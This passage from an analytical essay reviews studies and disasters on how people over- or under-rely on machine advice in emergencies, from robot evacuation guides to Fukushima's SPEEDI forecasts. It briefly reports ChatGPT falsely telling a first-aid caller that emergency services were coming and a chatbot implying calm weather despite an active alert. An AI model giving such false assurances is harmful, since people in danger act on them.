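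All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it get lost on the way to the room. In small follow-up studies, researchers tried to make the robot less credible. For several volunteers, it stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups followed it.

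The right choice in the main experiment is unclear. The volunteers saw smoke on the route they knew and a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" pointing to a back exit. Even someone who had seen the robot get lost might sensibly have followed its directions. The dark room is a better test, because anyone who can see furniture across the way out should turn round. The clearest evidence of over-reliance therefore comes from the few volunteers, out of 16, who went towards it anyway.

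The volunteers may also have followed the robot for reasons that would not apply in a real fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: the volunteers may have realised they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

The same group got a different result in virtual emergencies. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide. In the group's simulations, about 70% of people chose the robot's guidance when first given the option in an emergency. But if the robot had earlier led them by a slow, roundabout route, most refused to use it again. The researchers suspect that people in the smoke-filled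 building, who had little time to think, came to see the robot as an authority figure.

In another test with a physical robot, people were far less likely to follow it. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a simulated evacuation, run by a different team, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. That team was studying crowds, where people can follow each other instead of a machine, which may explain part of the difference. Wagner, who also worked on the staged fire, warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will show how people react to a real emergency.

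### Random advice about drone strikes

The staged fire had no clear right answer, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task that did. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half of the 12 trials, and nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right.

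| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people who had heard the robot disagree would have done better by tossing a coin.

A rational participant who knew that the robot was guessing would have ignored it. The participants didn't know this, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes. With only two possible answers, it made sense for them to switch whenever they thought the robot was more likely to be right than they were. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so they were right to switch given their mistaken belief that the robot was better at the task.

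The task gave participants little chance to discover how accurate the robot was. If someone is right 60% of the time and works with a robot that is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree in 42% of trials, or about five in twelve. A robot that guesses will disagree in about six in twelve. Without feedback, nobody could tell these robots apart in one session. Emergency managers are often in a similar position, because a single flood shows very little about whether a 30% forecast was right.

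Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might do better if they had to deliberate before seeing the AI's advice. However, their participants had already committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it, and most still switched. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had started out more confident, averaging 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched.

The robot's physical form mattered very little. People reversed their answers about as often when a life-sized robot was in the room as when the robot appeared on a screen, and they still changed 65% of answers when the machine only displayed text. However, the task was not especially stressful, and the participants were not soldiers.

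People seem more guarded when a machine's advice is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood morality at all. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice", and none described following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and someone who has followed a machine may sincerely describe the choice as their own.

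If people respond differently to intelligence and moral advice from machines, officials who would resist a machine's moral opinion may still accept one built into an evacuation recommendation.

### ChatGPT as the emergency operator

*Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 25 students and staff without first-aid training. Between February and April 2024, each participant entered a cubicle containing a mannequin that bled from a deep shoulder wound. Their only help was ChatGPT-3, which acted as a 911 call taker over a speaker. Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5.

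Only five of the 25 controlled the bleeding, which required pressing a cloth or gauze firmly on the wound until the end. Yet the 20 who failed trusted ChatGPT about as much as the five who succeeded, giving it an average rating of 18.6 out of 25, compared with 18.0. The two groups also felt about equally capable.

ChatGPT's instructions were patchy. It told 96% of participants to apply pressure but only 72% to maintain it, and it told about half to move the victim's body, which can cause harm. In one session that Grace and colleagues present as typical, the participant reported that the victim was not breathing, and ChatGPT moved on to treating the wound without mentioning resuscitation. It later said that emergency services were on their way, though it had never asked for an address.

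Ideally, participants would have kept pressing and asked questions whenever the instructions ran out, but they mostly answered ChatGPT's questions, and only 11% of their turns included a question of their own. Over-reliance doesn't fully explain the results, though. Successful and unsuccessful participants received mostly the same instructions, so some people failed because they didn't carry out good advice. The study also lacked comparison groups with a human call taker or with no help, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the first aid better or worse.

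ChatGPT-3 is long out of date, so its gaps in first aid are now only of historical interest. The more lasting finding may be that people couldn't tell from the conversation whether they were doing well. A caller helping a real victim would have no evaluator to correct a mistaken impression.

A larger study of health advice, published in *Nature Medicine*, found that good information often failed to pass between people and chatbots. Participants read medical scenarios and consulted chatbots about them. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, and that 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to the emergency room. The models had named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor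 replacement?*, but participants often described the symptoms incompletely and didn't reliably adopt the correct answer. Ideally, they would have given the full symptoms and then asked which of the suggested conditions was most urgent. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since retired the model in the study and says its current ones are much better at health questions. Better models may also ask for the missing symptoms, which would remove part of the problem.

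### Refusing the better algorithm

The evidence for under-reliance comes from a different kind of choice. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 German students to imagine running a service business. Each student had to assign the work to an algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time or a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time. Students earned €4 if the work succeeded, and they saw the decks of cards that would decide the outcome, so they could check the odds.

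The groups differed only in the story they were given. Three stories had potentially serious consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal cases), and three had minor ones (matching couples on a dating site, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). A participant trying to earn the most money would have chosen the algorithm every time, for an average of €2.80 instead of €2.40.

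49% of students chose the human expert in the serious cases, compared with 29% in the minor ones (p = .014). Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people usually think harder about important decisions. Each additional point on a 0-to-10 scale of seriousness lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by about 3.9 percentage points. Familiarity with the task made no significant difference.

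The experiment shows clear aversion, since students knew that the algorithm was better and rejected it anyway. Its implications for real emergencies are less clear. A wrong choice cost the same few cents on average whether the story was about brain scans or recipes, so students only imagined the higher stakes. Some students may also have answered as they would in real life, where a success rate isn't the only consideration. For example, a wrongly convicted defendant can demand an explanation from a lawyer but may not get one from a program.

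A second laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026), also found that people are less willing to use a visibly superior algorithm when a decision is especially important. The two experiments are not fully independent, because two researchers who ran the first, Filiz and Spiwoks, are also listed on the second's 2024 working paper. Earlier results were mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier and others in which the size of the consequences had no effect.

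Older research also found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* cites six 2019 experiments by Logg and colleagues in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating quantities in a picture and predicting how popular songs would be. Logg's participants were adjusting their own guesses, whereas Filiz's students had to reject a human expert to use the algorithm. The two results are compatible because a person can trust an algorithm more than their own guess and still prefer a doctor to either.

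### What emergency professionals do

Zhong and Xu (*Risk Analysis*, 2026) tested 322 Chinese emergency officials who, unlike students and online volunteers, might have to defend an evacuation order at an inquiry. Their experiment varied whether an AI's recommendation fitted the officials' own way of reasoning and whether it expressed emotional empathy. Fitting their reasoning strongly increased the officials' willingness to adopt the advice, while empathy had a smaller, separate effect.

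Zhong and Xu's explanation is that officials worry about liability and feel safer with a recommendation they could have reached by their own reasoning, because they can defend it more easily if the decision goes wrong. The result resembles the link between value match and trust among military medics, although the officials responded to a style of reasoning rather than a set of value weights.

An ideal official would be wary of preferring advice based on familiar reasoning, because advice based on different reasoning is more likely to expose a mistake. Liability therefore gives officials a motive to reject the recommendations that could help them most, and gives designers a motive to produce advice that sounds familiar.

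Professionals can also make mistakes before they receive any recommendation. In two experiments led by Noah Dormady and described by Ohio State University, 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials and 227 students received forecasts of an approaching hurricane and decided whether, when and whom to evacuate. The storm was Hurricane Rita, which struck near the Texas–Louisiana border in 2005, but the researchers didn't tell the participants this. The researchers first tested how well each person could use probabilities.

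Officials who scored well on the numeracy test ordered evacuations about nine hours earlier than those who didn't. The less numerate officials also evacuated tens of thousands more people than necessary. More complete forecasts, which included alternative storm tracks, added 16.6 to 22.8 hours of warning. Dormady attributes the weaker decisions to a lack of training in probability and risk.

The researchers scored decisions against Rita's actual path, so an ideal participant would have evacuated only the areas it hit, and done so early. This standard relies partly on hindsight, because it counts a justified evacuation as unnecessary if the storm turns away. The extra hours of warning are better evidence, though an early order also depends on a less certain forecast.

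This result partly supports the view that software should supply forecasts and leave the choice to people, because fuller information helped without any recommendation. But an official who can't interpret a 15% chance of flooding can't apply a 10% or 25% threshold to it either, and will do badly with a table of expected deaths unless trained.

Emergency managers describe themselves as cautious about AI. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), based on workshops with US managers, reports worries about bias, accuracy and systems that don't show how they reach a decision. The managers wanted AI to supplement human judgement when lives are at stake. In a survey of crisis communicators described in the Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises*, US professionals saw more risk of harm from adopting AI, while UK professionals were more inclined to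 experiment with it.

Behaviour doesn't always match this caution. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect chatbot-generated graphic of where high winds might strike. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports the case as described by Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already pervasive in state and local disaster departments. One incident can't show how often managers fail to check AI output, but it does show that surveys of attitudes are a poor guide to what happens during a storm.

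### What time pressure does

Emergencies leave little time to check advice, so people might follow bad advice more often. The clearest evidence comes from *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), in which 28 trained specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

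The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Specialist with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Specialists relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a measure similar to the weight of advice. This helped them on average, since hurried specialists with the AI made smaller errors than unhurried specialists without it.

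The harm appears only when estimates are judged against a decision threshold. Certain genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold could lead to the wrong treatment. Specialists switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 cases, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. Although the AI made estimates more accurate on average, these switches did slightly more harm than good. The same could happen with a flood forecast that improves most probabilities but moves a few to the wrong side of the evacuation threshold.

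Specialists changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 38 cases, about 7% of all estimates, and the rate was the same with and without the countdown. But the wrong answers they adopted under time pressure were off by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. Each average comes from only 19 cases. The 7% also understates how often specialists gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong, because the total includes cases where the AI was right or the specialist was wrong from the start. However, some answers would probably have changed after two weeks even without AI, and the study had no control group to measure this.

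Rosbach and colleagues found that specialists mostly did not change their minds when the AI contradicted them, whether or not the AI was right. An ideal specialist would have relied on the AI only for the images it read well, but few did.

A second analysis of the experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), looked at cases where the specialist's first estimate was wrong. Specialists gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one, so the two errors could reinforce each other. Under the countdown, this tendency was weaker, but specialists relied on the AI more overall.

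A system that shares its user's mistakes is therefore most dangerous when the user has time to think, while in a rush the main danger is inaccuracy, whether or not the system resembles the user.

Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and one from 2022 in which it reduced dependence. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people with 10 seconds rejected wrong predictions less often than people with 25. The results may be mixed because reading advice and checking it both take time, and a hurried person may skip either. A countdown is also a poor imitation of an emergency. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressure from a pile of waiting samples, not from a time limit on each one. The same is true of a dispatcher with calls in a queue.

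### Warnings to the public

Residents may now receive disaster warnings from AI as well as from the government. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. People trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When both sources gave the same warning, trust rose further, as did people's intention to protect themselves. When the sources conflicted, people thought more about how much they might regret the wrong choice and tended to follow the more severe warning.

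Following the more severe warning is often sensible. If preparing for a flood costs a household a twentieth of what the flood would, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. When the AI's warning is more severe than the government's, a resident who trusts the government more but can't rule out that the AI is right may well put the probability above that. But if people always follow the worst warning, their actions will depend on the most alarmist source. The experiments measured what people said they would do, which is easier than actually leaving home at midnight.

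Current chatbots can give both false reassurance and false alarms. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude by replaying 69 cases in which a US weather alert was active. The assistant never gave false reassurance when it had access to the alert, but without access it implied that conditions were calm in 38% of cases. When it was instructed to disclose what information it lacked, the rate was 45%, which was not significantly different. Even with access to alerts, the assistant raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases where there was no alert when given a neutral prompt, though a more carefully designed prompt reduced this to zero.

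No residents took part in that study, so it measures the advice and not whether anyone would follow it. But together the two findings suggest that a badly configured assistant could send many people on needless journeys, if they follow the more severe of two warnings. Some people will also stay where they are if they ask only the chatbot and it has no access to the alert.

The evidence is mixed on whether people forgive machines less than humans. Researchers have often assumed that they do, and that one visible mistake would therefore ruin a warning system. Filiz and colleagues quote 2015 work by Dietvorst and others in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. But in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, a study of 250 participants, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors,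 whether the error was minor or severe.

Both results can be true. People may be angrier with a human because the human should have taken more care, but still expect the human to learn from the mistake and the machine to repeat it. An agency whose AI sends out a wrong evacuation route might then face less outrage than a careless official would, but fewer people might obey its next alert. Nobody has yet shown this in a real warning system.

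### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people quite different choices.

| Experiment | The choice | What people knew about the machine's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues, staged fire | Follow the robot or find another way out | Some had just seen it fail | 37 of 42 followed |
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone strikes | Keep or reverse one's own answer | Nothing | Most reversed |
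| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology | Keep or adjust an expert estimate | They could compare it with the image | Most resisted contradictory advice |
| Filiz and colleagues, serious cases | Appoint an algorithm or a human expert | The exact success rate | 49% rejected the algorithm |

Timing explains much of the contrast. Filiz's students decided calmly, in advance, whether an algorithm should do a job, whereas the volunteers in the smoke and the drone operators already had the machine in front of them and no human expert to turn to. Both patterns could occur in evacuation planning. One county's commissioners might refuse to buy software that would save lives, while a duty officer in a neighbouring county that did buy it might follow its advice without checking it.

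Asking people to decide before they see the advice is not enough to stop them from following a machine when it is wrong. Drone operators and pathologists both decided first, but most of the operators gave way to the machine and most of the pathologists didn't. The operators were relying on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second, while the pathologists still had the slide in front of them and years of training in how to read it. People seem to resist a machine when they can check its advice independently. This can also make them too reluctant to change their minds when the machine is right, as the pathologists were.

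Mistakes had the most effect when people saw them during the emergency. The robot's earlier wandering did not deter people once the building filled with smoke, but some were deterred when it pointed to a blocked room. The virtual maze is an exception, perhaps because people at a computer were calm enough to remember how the robot had performed. Physical presence alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Holbrook's robot was equally persuasive in the room and on a screen.

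*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (2026) proposes Relative Advantage Theory to explain such differences and reports initial evidence consistent with the theory's core assumptions. Holbrook's participants reversed their answers more often the more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves, which at least fits the ordinary meaning of "relative advantage". Initial evidence of this kind can't yet rule out other explanations, such as deference to authority.

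If reliance depends mostly on whether people can check the advice, officials will tend to accept a storm-surge forecast that they can't reproduce at midnight. They could check the threshold against their own values, as a pathologist checks advice against the slide, but only if the screen shows the threshold. If it is hidden, they are like Holbrook's participants, who had a confident answer and nothing to compare it with.

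## What happened in dispatch centres and in past disasters

Laboratory volunteers know that nobody will die if they follow bad advice or reject good advice, but dispatchers handling real emergencies can't assume that. Two randomised trials have tested algorithmic advice on dispatchers during such emergencies. Lee, Kim and Chang found no others in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), their review of 18 studies published since 2021. In eleven of the other studies, researchers built a model and tested it only on past records, with no dispatcher acting on its output.

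### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and then talk the caller through CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. The model updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a fixed threshold, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

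The main analysis covered 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 93.1% of the calls with an alert and 90.5% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15). The alerts didn't make them noticeably faster either. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in the control group.

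The model detected 85.0% of the cardiac arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. In 22 of the trial's calls, the dispatcher missed the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but do not report how often dispatchers accepted them overall.

There was also little room for the alerts to improve recognition, because dispatchers without them already recognised nine in ten of these arrests. Following every alert would have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile one.

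False alarms gave dispatchers a reason to discount the alerts. About 82% of the alerts in the intervention group were false, or between four and five for every real cardiac arrest flagged. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no explanation for its predictions, so a dispatcher couldn't tell whether it had detected a relevant phrase or misrecognised a word. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues would have given the dispatchers more training.

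But the false alerts were less of a burden than the 82% suggests, because nearly two-thirds of them concerned patients who received a full emergency response anyway. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Ambulance trips with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%.

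Setting the alert's threshold involves a value judgement about whether recognising one more arrest is worth 28 unneeded responses. Dispatchers seem to have used a stricter standard. When they judged a call to be a cardiac arrest, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the model. Some may have ignored alerts because they doubted the model, and others because they weren't willing to send so many unneeded ambulances. The trial measured whether dispatchers recognised the arrest, not why they ignored alerts, so it can't separate doubt about the model's predictions from disagreement with the value trade-off.

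Better recognition might not have saved many more lives. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in only 65% of the calls with alerts and 62% of those without. So about three in ten callers got no instructions even though the dispatcher had recognised the arrest, a problem that alerts don't address.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance in Sweden

Swedish dispatchers followed their software much more often. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two regions where several low-priority patients sometimes wait for the same ambulance. When one became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients in the software. The software then randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed nothing. After conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher chose a patient.

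The researchers judged these choices using the National Early Warning Score, which summarises vital signs such as pulse and temperature. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied. The trial covered 1,245 such situations between 2021 and 2024.

| How the first ambulance was assigned | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
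| By dispatchers without the software | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the software | 68.3% |
| By always following the software | 72.2% |

Dispatchers who could see the mark sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of situations, compared with 54.0% for those who couldn't. The advice therefore changed about 27 decisions in every 100. The last row of the table suggests that dispatchers would have done even better if they had overruled the software less, but the researchers calculated that row afterwards, and no dispatchers actually worked that way.

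The mark was red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it wasn't. Red marks were correct more often than orange ones (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed the two colours at nearly the same rate (81.7% for red and 80.3% for orange), and that small difference in how often they followed them could be due to chance. This is field evidence that telling people how certain a forecast is may not change how often they follow it.

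Ignoring the colour did little harm in this case, because even the orange marks were right more often than dispatchers working alone. If dispatchers had followed the red marks and decided the orange cases themselves, 71.8% of choices would have been correct, slightly fewer than if they had always followed the software.

The overall benefit is uncertain. Spangler and colleagues stopped their trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because it had to go into a doctoral thesis, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = .047). The researchers filled in missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they acknowledge that a different set of random numbers can make the result non-significant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the comparison when the software showed them nothing. That would mean they wanted the advice, but it would also weaken the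 randomisation. Lee and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

Dispatchers may also have relied on the software less over time. The odds that a dispatcher followed it fell by an estimated 2% a month (p = .07). Spangler and colleagues treat this as no evidence of change, which is fair for a single non-significant result. But a decline of that size, if real, would reduce the odds by about a fifth each year.

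The risk score also reflects a value judgement, because its designers weighted the model's four predicted outcomes 4:2:1:1. Two hypothetical patients show how much this weighting can matter.

| Predicted outcome | Weight | Breathless patient | Frail patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal breathing, circulation or consciousness when the crew arrives | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Transport with lights and sirens | 2 | 10% | 10% |
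| Treatment by the ambulance crew | 1 | 40% | 50% |
| Hospital admission within 3 days or death within 30 | 1 | 30% | 70% |

The breathless patient scores 2.5 and the frail patient 2.2, so the breathless patient gets the ambulance. With equal weights, the scores would be 1.2 and 1.5, and the frail patient would get it. The designers' weights put patients who are in a bad state now ahead of those likely to be in hospital or dead within weeks. That is reasonable if an ambulance can do more for the first group.

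However, the designers chose the weights to make the score behave like the National Early Warning Score, which moves the value judgement into a measure that other people designed. A patient in severe pain with normal vital signs will score low on that measure, and sending that patient the first ambulance would count as a mistake. Dispatchers could click on the mark for more information about the assessment, but the mark itself showed only who came first and how confident the model was.

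The trial also left out many of the harder conflicts. Dispatchers excluded situations in which one patient had called more than 30 minutes before another, was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia, or was much easier to reach. In the remaining situations, the choice depended mainly on who was sickest. The 80.9% therefore measures reliance on a medical ranking, and dispatchers might resist software that recommended passing over someone who had waited an hour.

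The two tools also entered the work differently. In Copenhagen, an alert arrived unrequested during a call, and the dispatcher could test it by asking whether the patient was breathing. In Sweden, dispatchers requested the comparison when they had to choose between patients, whose calls nurses had taken. The contrast fits the laboratory pattern in which people resist a machine's advice when they can check it for themselves. It could also reflect the false alarms, since ranking patients who all need an ambulance can't lead to one being sent to somebody who doesn't.

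### Radiation forecasts at Fukushima

Researchers can't run randomised trials of nuclear accidents or record floods, so the evidence on large disasters comes from inquiries and from people who were involved. These accounts can show in detail how advice fails, but not how common each failure is, because investigators seldom study disasters in which the advice worked. Each disaster also happened only once, so nobody knows what officials would have done with different information.

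Japan had a computer system for the kind of accident that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, forecasts where the wind will carry radioactive material and how large a dose people will receive. To forecast the dose, it needs reactor data on how much material is escaping. The system that supplied those data failed, so operators assumed a small standard release every hour. The resulting maps showed where a plume would go and when, but not how dangerous it would be.

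The government based its orders on distance from the plant. On the evening of 11 March it told people within 3 kilometres to leave, and it then extended the zone twice. The *Wrap-up and Recommendations* of the cabinet-appointed Investigation Committee later compared the main orders with the forecasts.

| Order | Where SPEEDI predicted the plume would go |
|---|---|
| 12 March, 05:44: leave the area within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south |
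| 12 March, 18:25: leave the area within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea from 20:00 until the next morning |
| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors between 20 and 30 km | Over land until the early hours of 16 March, then out to sea |

On 12 March, the wind blew out to sea for long periods, during which people could leave. The forecasts mattered most on 15 March, when the plant released a large amount of radioactive material. Many residents left despite the order to stay indoors. The committee thinks some people who left Minamisoma and Namie that evening may have travelled in the same direction as the plume. Advice to wait until the next morning could have reduced their exposure.

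The forecasts were available in time. Chino, of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, reports in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* that the nuclear safety agency's emergency centre received one at 06:51 on 15 March. It predicted contamination north-west of the plant, and the plume reached that area that evening. Chino compared the forecasts with later measurements and found that they tracked the main plumes to within a few hours. They did badly on the nearly windless mornings of 12 and 13 March.

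Parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, was more critical, concluding that without data on the release, SPEEDI was not accurate or reliable enough to draw evacuation zones. The two inquiries considered different uses of the system, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A map without doses can show people who are leaving which road to avoid and when to wait, but not whether people 25 kilometres away need to leave.

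Few officials had considered the second use. The Investigation Committee found that many of those responsible believed SPEEDI could not be used for evacuations once the reactor data were lost. An official guideline explained how to run it without those data, but the agencies had never agreed whether this applied to evacuations. They also hadn't decided who would use the forecasts if the local emergency centre stopped working, as it did. SPEEDI supplied information without a recommendation, as SAPEA would prefer for hard choices, but it had no effect on the evacuation orders because nobody had the job of using its maps to make decisions.

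Ministers had to weigh the danger of radiation against the danger of moving people. On 15 March, they considered evacuating everyone within 30 kilometres. This would have added 150,000 evacuees and taken several days, during which a large release could have caught people on the road. They chose to keep residents indoors. They were aware of this value trade-off, at least roughly, and made it themselves.

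SPEEDI mapped the radioactive plume but not the risks of evacuation, such as the effect of a long bus journey on a bedridden patient. Soldiers moved patients from Futaba Hospital on a journey of more than five hours to a school gymnasium. According to *A Simple Survey of the Preparation Situation for Resident's Evacuation*, about 2,000 people died because the evacuation worsened their existing illnesses, while nobody suffered acute radiation sickness. These figures don't show that the evacuation was a mistake, since it also kept people away from the radiation. But even an official who had followed SPEEDI perfectly would have had no warning of the deaths from evacuation.

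More information might not have led to faster decisions either. NAIIC notes that SPEEDI results published on 23 March showed high radiation in some areas within 30 kilometres of the plant, yet the government took about a month to evacuate those areas.

Secrecy did further damage. Officials at first agreed to withhold many of the calculations because they feared the public would find them confusing. The chief cabinet secretary overruled them on 25 April, and the agencies had published the results by 3 May. By then, according to NAIIC, people had seen a map that experts had worked out afterwards from radiation measurements, and mistakenly believed that the government had possessed it during the accident and ignored it. They were right, though, to suspect that the government had held unpublished forecasts. The episode supports the reply to John that concealment is risky when people are likely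 to discover it.

### A firm number at Grand Forks

Most people in Grand Forks, North Dakota, misread the forecast for the 1997 Red River flood. On 28 February, the US National Weather Service forecast that the river would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if the weather was average. City officials added a 3-foot margin to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet. The dikes broke on 18 April, and the river peaked at 54.4 feet.

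The flood covered nearly 90% of the area and caused $3.6 billion of damage in Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, across the river, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). The flood killed nobody in the area.

The 49-foot figure was roughly a middle estimate. *Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's review of its own performance, found that the river had reached or passed the higher figure for six of the twelve earlier outlooks it checked, including the one for 1997. But many users took the two figures as the lowest and highest possible levels. When the service later issued forecasts of the flood's peak, some people treated those as maximums too.

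The figure seemed more certain because the service kept repeating it. The service published it in February and again in March, and went on citing it after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April whose effects it had not yet assessed. The figure was also only 0.2 feet above the record set in 1979, in a flood the city had survived. Forecasters hoped that predicting a record would alarm people, but many residents concluded that they were ready.

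Choosing the height of a dike means weighing the cost of building it against the risk of losing what is behind it. The 3-foot margin settled that trade-off, but no one stated how much risk was being accepted. The National Research Council reports that forecasts for earlier floods at East Grand Forks had been off by about 10%, or some 5 feet for a flood of this size. If the possible crests followed a bell curve centred on 49 feet with a standard deviation of 5 feet, the chance of the river rising above 52 feet would have been about 27%. Officials had no such figure, so they could unknowingly accept a one-in-four chance of losing the city that they would have rejected had they known about it.

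Upstream, Fargo gave up certain streets to protect the rest of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. Giving up a street makes sense only if the whole city might flood, and people who expected 49 feet, the single number in the forecast, had little reason to consider it.

The forecasts finally rose in small steps, from 50 feet on 14 April to 54 feet on the evening of 18 April. The service raised them because it had realised that its method for converting the flow of water into a height was inaccurate near record levels, not because it expected more water. After each increase, crews prepared to add "just one more foot" to the dikes. Each step was reasonable by itself, but by the time this approach had clearly failed, crews could no longer move people and materials to protect critical buildings or neighbourhoods on higher ground.

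Part of the responsibility lies with city officials' request for a single-number forecast. The National Research Council argues that the science didn't justify one, and that relying on it effectively handed the city's responsibility to the forecasters. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (2007) identifies a trade-off here between the desire for certainty and the risk of missing an event.

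A range might not have solved the problem. When the National Weather Service asked users what they would prefer, some wanted a range, others one best estimate and others probabilities. Some of those who wanted a range said they would use only the highest value. Using the highest value would have led to higher dikes in 1997, but in other years it would mean paying for protection against floods that never came.

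Grand Forks is therefore mainly evidence about disclosing uncertainty. The forecasters had no value weights to disclose, because it was up to the city to decide how much risk to accept. The case also shows that the city's threshold is of little use without a probability to compare it with. Even if officials had agreed in advance to accept no more than a 5% chance of flooding, they couldn't have worked out how high to build from a forecast of "49 feet".

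### Propaganda in a summary of the Myanmar earthquake

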